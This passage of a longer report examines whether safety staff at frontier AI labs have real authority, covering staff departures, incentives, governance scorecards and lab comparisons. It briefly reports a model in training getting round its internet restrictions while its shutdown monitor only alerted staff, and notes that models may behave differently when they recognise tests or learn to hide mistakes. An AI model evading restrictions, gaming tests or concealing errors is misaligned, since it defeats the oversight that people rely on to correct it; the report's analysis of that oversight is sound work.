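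None of these studies focuses on safety staff at the frontier labs, where most public accounts come from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said that communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), but he didn't say why he was leaving. His letter suggests that this difficulty isn't limited to OpenAI, but it contains no details that outsiders could check.

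The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers in autumn 2026 may have made their colleagues more cautious, whatever the reason for it. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, its former chief futurist, replied that whether such a drastic step was justified depended heavily on the kind of information, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). Employees who don't know exactly what the three did can't be sure what is still safe to do, and some will say less than the rules allow.

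### How platforms withdrew their support

Trust and safety teams have already lost influence after a period of public support. After a backlash against online platforms began in 2016, the companies built up their trust and safety work. They hired lawyers and policy staff to withstand pressure from authoritarian governments, and several promised to follow the United Nations' principles on business and human rights. By 2025, according to Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* (2025), Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had made repeated layoffs, and platforms had withdrawn rules against hate speech and propaganda. Meta also added exceptions to its hate speech policy, which Platformer argues was an attempt to win favour with Donald Trump.

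Platformer blames several things for the retreat. Conservatives in the United States campaigned against content moderation for years, and Elon Musk's cuts at X encouraged Mark Zuckerberg to make smaller ones at Meta. Platformer also blames the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, which requires platforms to protect women and children and to accept audits. Platformer says the law turned an idealistic effort into a legal compliance task. US law required much less, so companies could relax their efforts there.

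Hardly anyone inside the companies objected in public. Staff at a professional conference in July 2025 said they feared for their jobs, and in some cases for their safety. Charlotte Willner, who leads their professional association, told Platformer that "the entire point of this industry is that nobody is supposed to see you." This invisibility makes a team easy to cut, because when its work goes well, nothing happens, and an executive looking for savings sees a large cost with no obvious result.

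The same staff said their jobs had mostly stayed the same because new laws had made companies pay attention to child safety. They were busy building age checks and systems to detect grooming. Legal duties seem to have preserved some safety work that companies did not keep up voluntarily, although they also narrowed it. Even child safety was not fully protected. Platformer cites an NBC report that hundreds of posts an hour were advertising child sexual abuse material on X after the company cut ties with the firm that had helped detect it.

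This is one journalist's interpretation, based partly on conversations at a conference, but it should worry safety staff at AI labs. In late 2026 they had unusual public support, and state lawsuits, protests and a White House accord were pushing executives to listen. Executives who want to show concern will agree to things they would refuse under less pressure. Staff who have gained chips or a place in planning meetings should get them written into the lab's rules while the pressure lasts.

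### Pay and promotion

A lab can invite evaluators to every meeting and still discourage them from speaking up by the way it decides promotions. Suppose one evaluator notices, well before launch, that the training data will teach a model to hide its mistakes. The researchers change the data, and by launch day nobody remembers the problem. Another evaluator finds a similar flaw two days before launch and works all weekend with the engineers to fix it. The second evaluator can make a much stronger case for promotion, even though the first did the lab more good.

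The committee can correct for this by asking researchers which of their plans changed because of a safety colleague and what would probably have happened otherwise. It should also hear from someone outside the research organisation, who has no reason to resent the delays an evaluator caused.

The committee can judge whether a warning was reasonable given what the evaluator knew at the time. If it counted the problems each person finds, evaluators would report trivial faults, or save up small ones to report separately. Counting smooth launches would be worse, since the easiest way to have one is to find nothing. An evaluator who lost part of her bonus for each false alarm would soon stop raising doubtful cases, because good reviewers produced slightly more false alarms than correct warnings in the earlier example of 20 launches.

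Researchers also need protection when they report problems with their own models. The person who trained a model is often the first to see it misbehave, but may put off investigating if reporting the problem would delay their project and promotion. If the lab credits them for the report, it can learn of the problem before an evaluator would find it.

Shares are harder to deal with, because safety staff at many labs own some of the company. An evaluator whose salary doesn't depend on launches may still expect a delay to cost her money. The effect isn't always large, and it can go the other way. Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay in November 2026. A lab can reduce the conflict by paying evaluators more in cash, or by giving them shares they can't sell for several years, so that a later disaster would cost them more than a missed launch date.

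### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The title of his Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", suggests that he thinks the company's trouble lies more in its culture than in any particular rule.

Robinson argues that people who have succeeded through extreme confidence lack the humility that dangerous technology requires. They start with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise", according to a passage quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. At OpenAI this means iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and then strengthens the safeguards. Robinson thinks this method guarantees regular failures that will grow as models become more capable. If one of them led to a permanent loss of control over AI, nobody could fix it.

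In one of his examples, a model in training got round its internet restrictions after OpenAI had strengthened its security following the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had designed its monitoring system to shut the model down automatically, but the system only alerted staff.

Robinson wants labs to rely more on safety experts from other fields, such as aviation and nuclear power. He says that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience in either. He also wants researchers to develop a better science of alignment before anyone builds significantly more capable models, because today's models may recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026), he felt he should have stayed to fight for these changes, but the company's pace made this nearly impossible.

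OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. Mint adds that the company is working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. OpenAI did pause training and shelve a model that autumn, which partly supports its reply. But both of that year's training pauses came after its models had misbehaved, the pattern Robinson criticises.

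爱范儿 reports that most of the 146 comments on Hacker News, a technology forum, were sceptical of him. Many readers questioned his motives, and some wanted anyone who leaves a lab on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Others answered that people without money can't afford to speak, and that having money doesn't make what they say false. His shares have little bearing on the claims that can be checked. For example, OpenAI could publish how many of its safety staff have worked in aviation or nuclear power.

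His claim that culture matters more than rules is harder to accept. The failed shutdown partly supports it, because OpenAI had already decided that the system should stop the model, and a second rule to the same effect would have added nothing. But a different rule might have helped, such as one letting an engineer refuse to start the run until someone had triggered the automatic stop and seen it work.

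Regulators can close a nuclear reactor or ground an airline's fleet, and staff in those industries learned their caution under that threat. If AI labs copied only this cautious attitude, they would leave out part of what made those industries safer.

Another limit of Robinson's experience is that the rules he worked with were fairly weak, since OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could only make recommendations. He saw those rules fail in a hurried company, which can't show how well strong rules would have worked.

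### What a manager can change

A manager can start many good habits without anyone's permission, but some will disappear as soon as they threaten a deadline.

| Habit | What a manager can do alone | What would protect it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing plans early | Invite evaluators to the first planning meeting | A rule that no large run starts until they have had the plan for a week |
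| Admitting doubt | Ask at each review what could go wrong, and answer first | Launch papers that have to include unresolved worries |
| Learning from other industries | Hire a safety engineer from an airline | That engineer's right to refuse an unsafe test |
| Rewarding bad news | Thank people for it and give them good reviews | Promotion rules that a new manager can't quietly drop |
| Taking more time between launches | Very little | A fixed waiting period, or a veto over the launch date |

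Robinson has a good case that culture matters for the first four habits, because a rule achieves little unless people are willing to follow it. Researchers can send evaluators a plan on time but leave out everything interesting. They will include more if they have found the evaluators helpful before, so the skills of Saxon's risk managers are worth learning even in a lab that gives safety staff strong formal powers.

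Managers also can't do much about what senior leaders say to staff. Sam Altman told the New Yorker that his "vibes" don't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. When employees raised concerns about OpenAI's contracts with the Pentagon, he told them that they didn't get to weigh in on military operations. That dispute was about how governments use force, so an employee could accept his answer and still expect him to listen to a warning about a model. But staff who hear both remarks may conclude that any objection is unwelcome, and a head of safety who runs excellent meetings can only partly correct that impression.

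Robinson complained most about the last habit in the table, sprinting from launch to launch. No team leader can slow that pace, because someone more senior sets the launch dates and competitors influence them. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one is a small example of something that can slow a company down.

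## Judging whether a lab's safety function has real standing

An evaluator at a lab can find out in an afternoon whether her team saw the plan for the next model before training started. Outsiders such as journalists, investors and job applicants have to rely on published rules, court papers, news reports and former staff. These sources are often enough to test a lab's claims, as long as outsiders remember that the lab may have rules that haven't been published.

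### A procedure for outsiders

Outsiders can use the same five checks as insiders, but they need different evidence.

| Check | Where to look | What would count against the lab |
|---|---|---|
| When safety staff come in | Safety reports on each model, for the dates of testing and of first internal use | Employees used the model widely before testing ended |
| What they can stop | The decision rules in the safety framework, and any launch or training run that safety staff stopped | Safety staff can only make recommendations |
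| What resources they control | The safety teams' share of compute, days of testing, unfilled posts | A pledge with no base or deadline, or staff who say they never got their share |
| Who can punish or overrule them | Reorganisation memos, board committee rules, dismissals | The safety chief's manager also answers for the launch date |
| What information they see | Incident reports, court filings, outside assessors' terms of access | Safety staff or directors learned of an incident from the press |

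General promises of oversight don't help much with any of these checks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists accountability among the features the policies share, so promising it does little to distinguish a lab.

With the table as a guide, an outsider can work in five steps.

1. Choose a cut-off date and save a copy of every document. Labs replace their rules, and an old copy may be the only proof of what they used to promise.
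2. Start with statements that carry a legal penalty if they are false, such as sworn testimony. Then use the company's other publications, people who speak under their own names and, last, anonymous sources.
3. Mark each check as shown, promised, contradicted or undisclosed. "Shown" requires an event or a number. "Promised" means that the lab has made a commitment but no outsider has seen it kept. "Contradicted" requires evidence that the lab falls short. Everything else is undisclosed.
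4. Ask the lab about the undisclosed items and note whether it answers.
5. Give the result as a range. The lower end counts only the checks marked as shown, and the upper end counts every check that nothing contradicts.

OpenAI, for example, scored between zero and three out of five in late November 2026. Mark Chen had promised safety staff an earlier role, so the first check counts as promised. The company's own framework contradicts the second, because the Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that OpenAI's leaders can also decide without the group's participation. The head of safety reports through the research organisation, which contradicts the fourth check. The other two are undisclosed, because OpenAI publishes neither its safety teams' share of compute nor a list of what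 they can see. The board committee's power to halt a release should be noted beside the score but not counted in it, because that power belongs to directors rather than safety staff.

A lab that published nothing would get a range of zero to five, because outsiders couldn't tell which score it deserved. That isn't a better result than OpenAI's, whose marks are low partly because it has published its rules and reporters follow it closely. OpenAI also revealed a weakness when it answered a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It said that external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so outside testers couldn't have prevented harm during that period. No other company in the index disclosed how its external tests relate to internal use, and some may do the same.

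### How much silence reveals

A lab's silence about a rule is evidence, though not proof, that the lab lacks it. Suppose 50 of 100 labs require the board's consent to dismiss the safety chief, and 30 of those 50 publish the rule. The 70 silent labs are the 20 that keep the rule private and the 50 that don't have it, so a silent lab has a 20 in 70 chance of having the rule, or about 29%. If only five of the 50 published it, the chance would be 45 in 95, or about 47%. Silence would then be almost no evidence, because 50% of all the labs have the rule.

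An outsider should therefore take silence more seriously when publishing would be easy or when the law requires it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe their internal governance, so a gap in that description is more suspicious than a gap in a blog post. Silence is also a worse sign when the lab used to publish the information. Few companies reveal what they pay a particular manager, so a lab that keeps its safety chief's bonus private is behaving normally.

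### The December 2025 evaluation of safety frameworks

The most detailed comparison of labs' written rules comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published the results in December 2025 and revised the paper in 2026.

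For each criterion, a company could score 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A zero means the subject is missing from the framework, 50% means moderate detail with important gaps, and 100% means the company could hardly do better. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency. Risk governance makes up a quarter of the total, and the rest covers how companies identify, analyse and treat risks.

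Five of the governance criteria bear directly on strategic standing.

| What the framework should describe | Highest score | Median of the 12 |
|---|---|---|
| An executive risk officer with sufficient resources | Anthropic, 75% | 0% |
| A central risk function | NVIDIA, 50% | 0% |
| People who can advise and challenge management on risk | OpenAI, G42 and NVIDIA, 50% | 10% |
| A system for reporting risk to senior managers and the board | Anthropic and OpenAI, 75% | 25% |
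| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | 0% |

Anthropic earned its 75% for the Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions and making sure the policy had enough resources. But Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge the people who made them, and the three lines model assigns those jobs to different lines.

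A central risk function coordinates all of a company's work on AI risk. NVIDIA got half marks for "teams tasked with risk management that have the authority and expertise to intervene", although it didn't specify their roles. An evaluator at NVIDIA who wanted to stop a launch would need to know which team has that authority and who can overrule it.

Anthropic had the highest total score, 34%, and OpenAI had 33%. The median was 18%. On governance alone, Anthropic scored 49%, G42 38% and OpenAI 35%. G42 is an AI company based in the United Arab Emirates, and SaferAI helped write its framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, but it is still a reason for caution about G42's high position. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have reached 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues think this gap may exist because companies haven't adopted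 practices that are already available. They also point out that companies with less capable models face less pressure to act on ambitious promises.

The totals are a poor guide to standing because so many other things count towards them, so the individual scores are more useful. The risk officer is one of six equally weighted criteria that together make up 20% of the governance score. A company that went from no risk officer to a perfect one would gain about three points on governance and less than one point overall.

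The evaluation covers only written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that it may underrate a company with strong private practices and overrate one that breaks its promises. xAI, for example, had committed to publishing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. The scores also don't measure how good a rule is. A company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch anything.

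Several of the scores also describe arrangements that have since changed. Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it rewrote in February 2026, dropping the pause pledge. OpenAI scored 90% for having a committee that advises management, the Safety Advisory Group. The group's former chair, Sandhini Agarwal, has since left. After the evaluation, OpenAI also decided to put safety and research under one manager.

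### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the latest edition of its index in July 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F, using 37 indicators in six areas. They worked mainly from public information. The institute also surveyed the companies, and five completed the survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI had answered for every earlier edition.

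The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Microsoft and Amazon weren't among the nine companies graded.

These grades are weaker evidence of strategic standing than their name suggests. Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth covers the company's legal structure and mission. A lab could do well on all four while its safety chief had no say over launches.

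Whistleblower protection affects the fourth and fifth checks, since staff who fear punishment pass on less information. The reviewers found that good policies didn't guarantee good behaviour. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which bars the person who signed it from criticising the company. They also cited complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind.

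In the part of the index that grades safety frameworks, the reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. The reviewers also said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the index's limits. It can't verify what companies report about themselves, and it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little. It doesn't fix how much each indicator counts within an area, so two reviewers could weigh the same evidence differently. Individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. The institute also has views of its own, and one indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence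 for now. That indicator affects the overall grade but not the governance grade.

The evidence ends on June 3, 2026, so the grades reflect Anthropic's new policy but not OpenAI's July reorganisation, the attack on Hugging Face or anything that followed.

The two assessments disagree about some companies. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 16% for governance and Google DeepMind 12%, while the index gave xAI a failing grade and Google DeepMind a C-. This is largely because they measure different things. xAI's strong written protections for whistleblowers earned it 75% on that criterion, while Google DeepMind's framework had nothing comparable. The index's reviewers could also consider other documents, survey answers and past behaviour. Averaging the two results would hide the fact that xAI's written protections are much better than its overall record.

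### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

In version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three bodies with a role in governing risk: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. It joined them with "and/or", so readers couldn't tell which had to be involved. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0, from September 2025, replaced all three names with "appropriate governance function".

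Google DeepMind no longer says which council approves a model, so outsiders can no longer ask who sits on it. The councils may still meet as before. Large companies often rename committees, and someone may have wanted to avoid updating a public document each time. The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute couldn't tell which body, if any, can halt a deployment independently of the company's executives. The institute recommends that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer and arrange independent audits.

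Microsoft has a chief responsible AI officer, but its framework doesn't clearly define the job, so Stelling and colleagues gave it only 25% for having a risk officer. Microsoft delegates authority over risks to designated senior executives, and its 75% for risk ownership was the highest score on that criterion. It also had the highest score for internal audit, 50%, because its framework falls under the company's independent audit procedures. It isn't clear whether the auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check that staff had followed procedures. Microsoft scored 0% for having people who can challenge management's decisions about risk, so an outsider can't tell from the framework who would do that.

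Amazon's framework is unusually specific about who is told when a model exceeds one of the company's critical thresholds. The testers report the result to the senior vice-president in charge of developing the model, the chief security officer and the lawyers. Two of the three recipients don't build models, which makes it harder for the development team to hide a result. But the rule covers only results above a threshold, so the security chief might never hear about a model that falls just short of one or behaves strangely in a way that no threshold covers. Stelling and colleagues found no executive risk officer, internal audit role or board committee in the framework.

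Meta's framework has clear criteria for whether a model can proceed and leaves the decisions to company leaders. Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for those criteria but 0% each for a risk officer, internal audit and board oversight. The index's reviewers, looking at evidence up to June 2026, also noted that Meta gives its board no power over deployment decisions. Meta has published no route for a safety employee overruled by those leaders to appeal to anyone above them.

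xAI's position is the weakest of the five. The index's reviewers found no defined decision-making authority and no advisory, audit or oversight body, and the Future of Life Institute saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In its August 2025 framework, xAI said that it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks were unjustifiable, without making this a firm commitment. The framework does protect staff who report violations, including to government agencies when public safety is in imminent danger. That protection matters more at a company where staff have few people to appeal to internally, but they can use it only after something has gone badly wrong.

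### The main labs compared

In the table, "2025" on its own means the entry comes from the framework that Stelling and colleagues scored that year. "June 2026" is the cutoff date for evidence in the Future of Life Institute's index. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon are the oldest, so anyone using them should first look for a newer framework.

| Lab | Who is responsible for safety or risk | Who can stop a release | Oversight from outside management |
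|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer (February 2026) | Executives; the board and Trust must approve certain Risk Reports (February 2026) | Board and Trust; the Trust can request outside reviews (April 2026) |
| OpenAI | Head of safety systems, within research (July 2026) | Executives (April 2025); the nonprofit's safety committee (October 2025) | Safety committee (October 2025); four outside assessors (November 2026) |
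| Google DeepMind | No officer named (September 2025) | Unclear (June 2026) | No audit mechanism found (June 2026) |
| Microsoft | Chief responsible AI officer, with duties unclear (2025) | Designated senior executives (2025) | Internal audit, with scope unclear (2025) |
| Meta | Company leaders; no risk officer named (2025) | Company leaders (2025) | No board power over deployment (June 2026) |
| xAI | Few details (August 2025) | No defined authority (June 2026) | No oversight body found (June 2026) |
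| Amazon | Testers report to three senior officials (2025) | Decision-makers set out in a written protocol (2025) | Some outside auditing; board role undisclosed (2025) |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only labs in the table that have published rules giving a named body outside management a say over releases. In both cases, directors or trustees hold that power. None of the seven labs has published a rule that lets its head of safety stop a launch until the chief executive or the board overrules her. Anthropic came closest in its May 2025 policy, which gave its officer a part in approving launches. Outsiders will have to ask any of these labs what its safety staff themselves can do.

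### Signs that standing may be nominal

Some patterns should make an outsider suspicious, but each can have an innocent cause, so they are most useful for deciding which records to ask for.

A lab can sensibly give its safety chief almost no staff if she has the authority to direct evaluators in other departments. An officer with two assistants can coordinate 50 of them if their managers have to make time for the tests she orders. If she has to ask for a favour each time, even an impressive title means little. An outsider can look for a budget in her name, or for a test that went ahead although another manager objected.

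Safety reviews often begin after the lab has set a launch date. Sales teams and engineers need a date to plan around, and a provisional one does no harm if the lab moves it when reviewers find a problem. The lab's past schedules would show whether it ever has. A few launches without a delay prove little. If reviewers find a reason to delay one model in ten, there is a 28% chance of no delays in 12 launches. The chance of none in 30 is only about 4%, so at a lab with that record, the reviewers are probably missing problems or losing arguments.

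A lab may have no record of anyone overruling its safety staff because the staff settle disputes early, because they have stopped objecting, or because nobody writes their objections down. To find out which, an outsider should ask for a list of training plans that changed after an evaluator commented on them, and for every objection, including any that staff later withdrew. If the lab refuses, the outsider can interview several former employees separately and ask each to describe the last serious objection they remember and what happened to it.

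Repeated departures of safety leaders attract the most press coverage, but people in this field change jobs often and rivals pay well. Suppose a lab has four safety leaders, and each has a 25% chance of leaving in any year for ordinary reasons. If they decide independently, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 26%. With six such labs, there is an 84% chance that at least one will have such a year, and journalists will write about that lab.

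OpenAI's departures are harder to attribute to chance, since they run from both leaders of Superalignment in 2024 to Johannes Heidecke and Agarwal in 2026. A fair test would still compare them with how often the company's research and product leaders left over the same period. It would also help to know how long each post stayed empty and whether the successor had the same powers. The reasons people give for leaving are better evidence if several people give the same reason independently. Jan Leike in 2024 and David Robinson in 2026 both blamed the company's push to release products, although Leike's well-known complaint may have influenced Robinson.

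Rules can also become vaguer from one version to the next. A company may have a good reason for this, such as learning that a threshold was badly chosen or that a fixed procedure didn't suit a new kind of model. Anthropic weakened its policy in 2026 but explained why at length, so critics could respond to its reasons. xAI gave no clear justification in August 2025 when it replaced "would" with "may" throughout its framework and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

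xAI also removed specific danger thresholds that had appeared in its draft. Stelling and colleagues report that Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The thresholds may have been too low, and xAI may have planned to remove them before it saw the results. Dated drafts and the test results would show which came first, and the safety staff who worked on the thresholds could say whether anyone had asked them.
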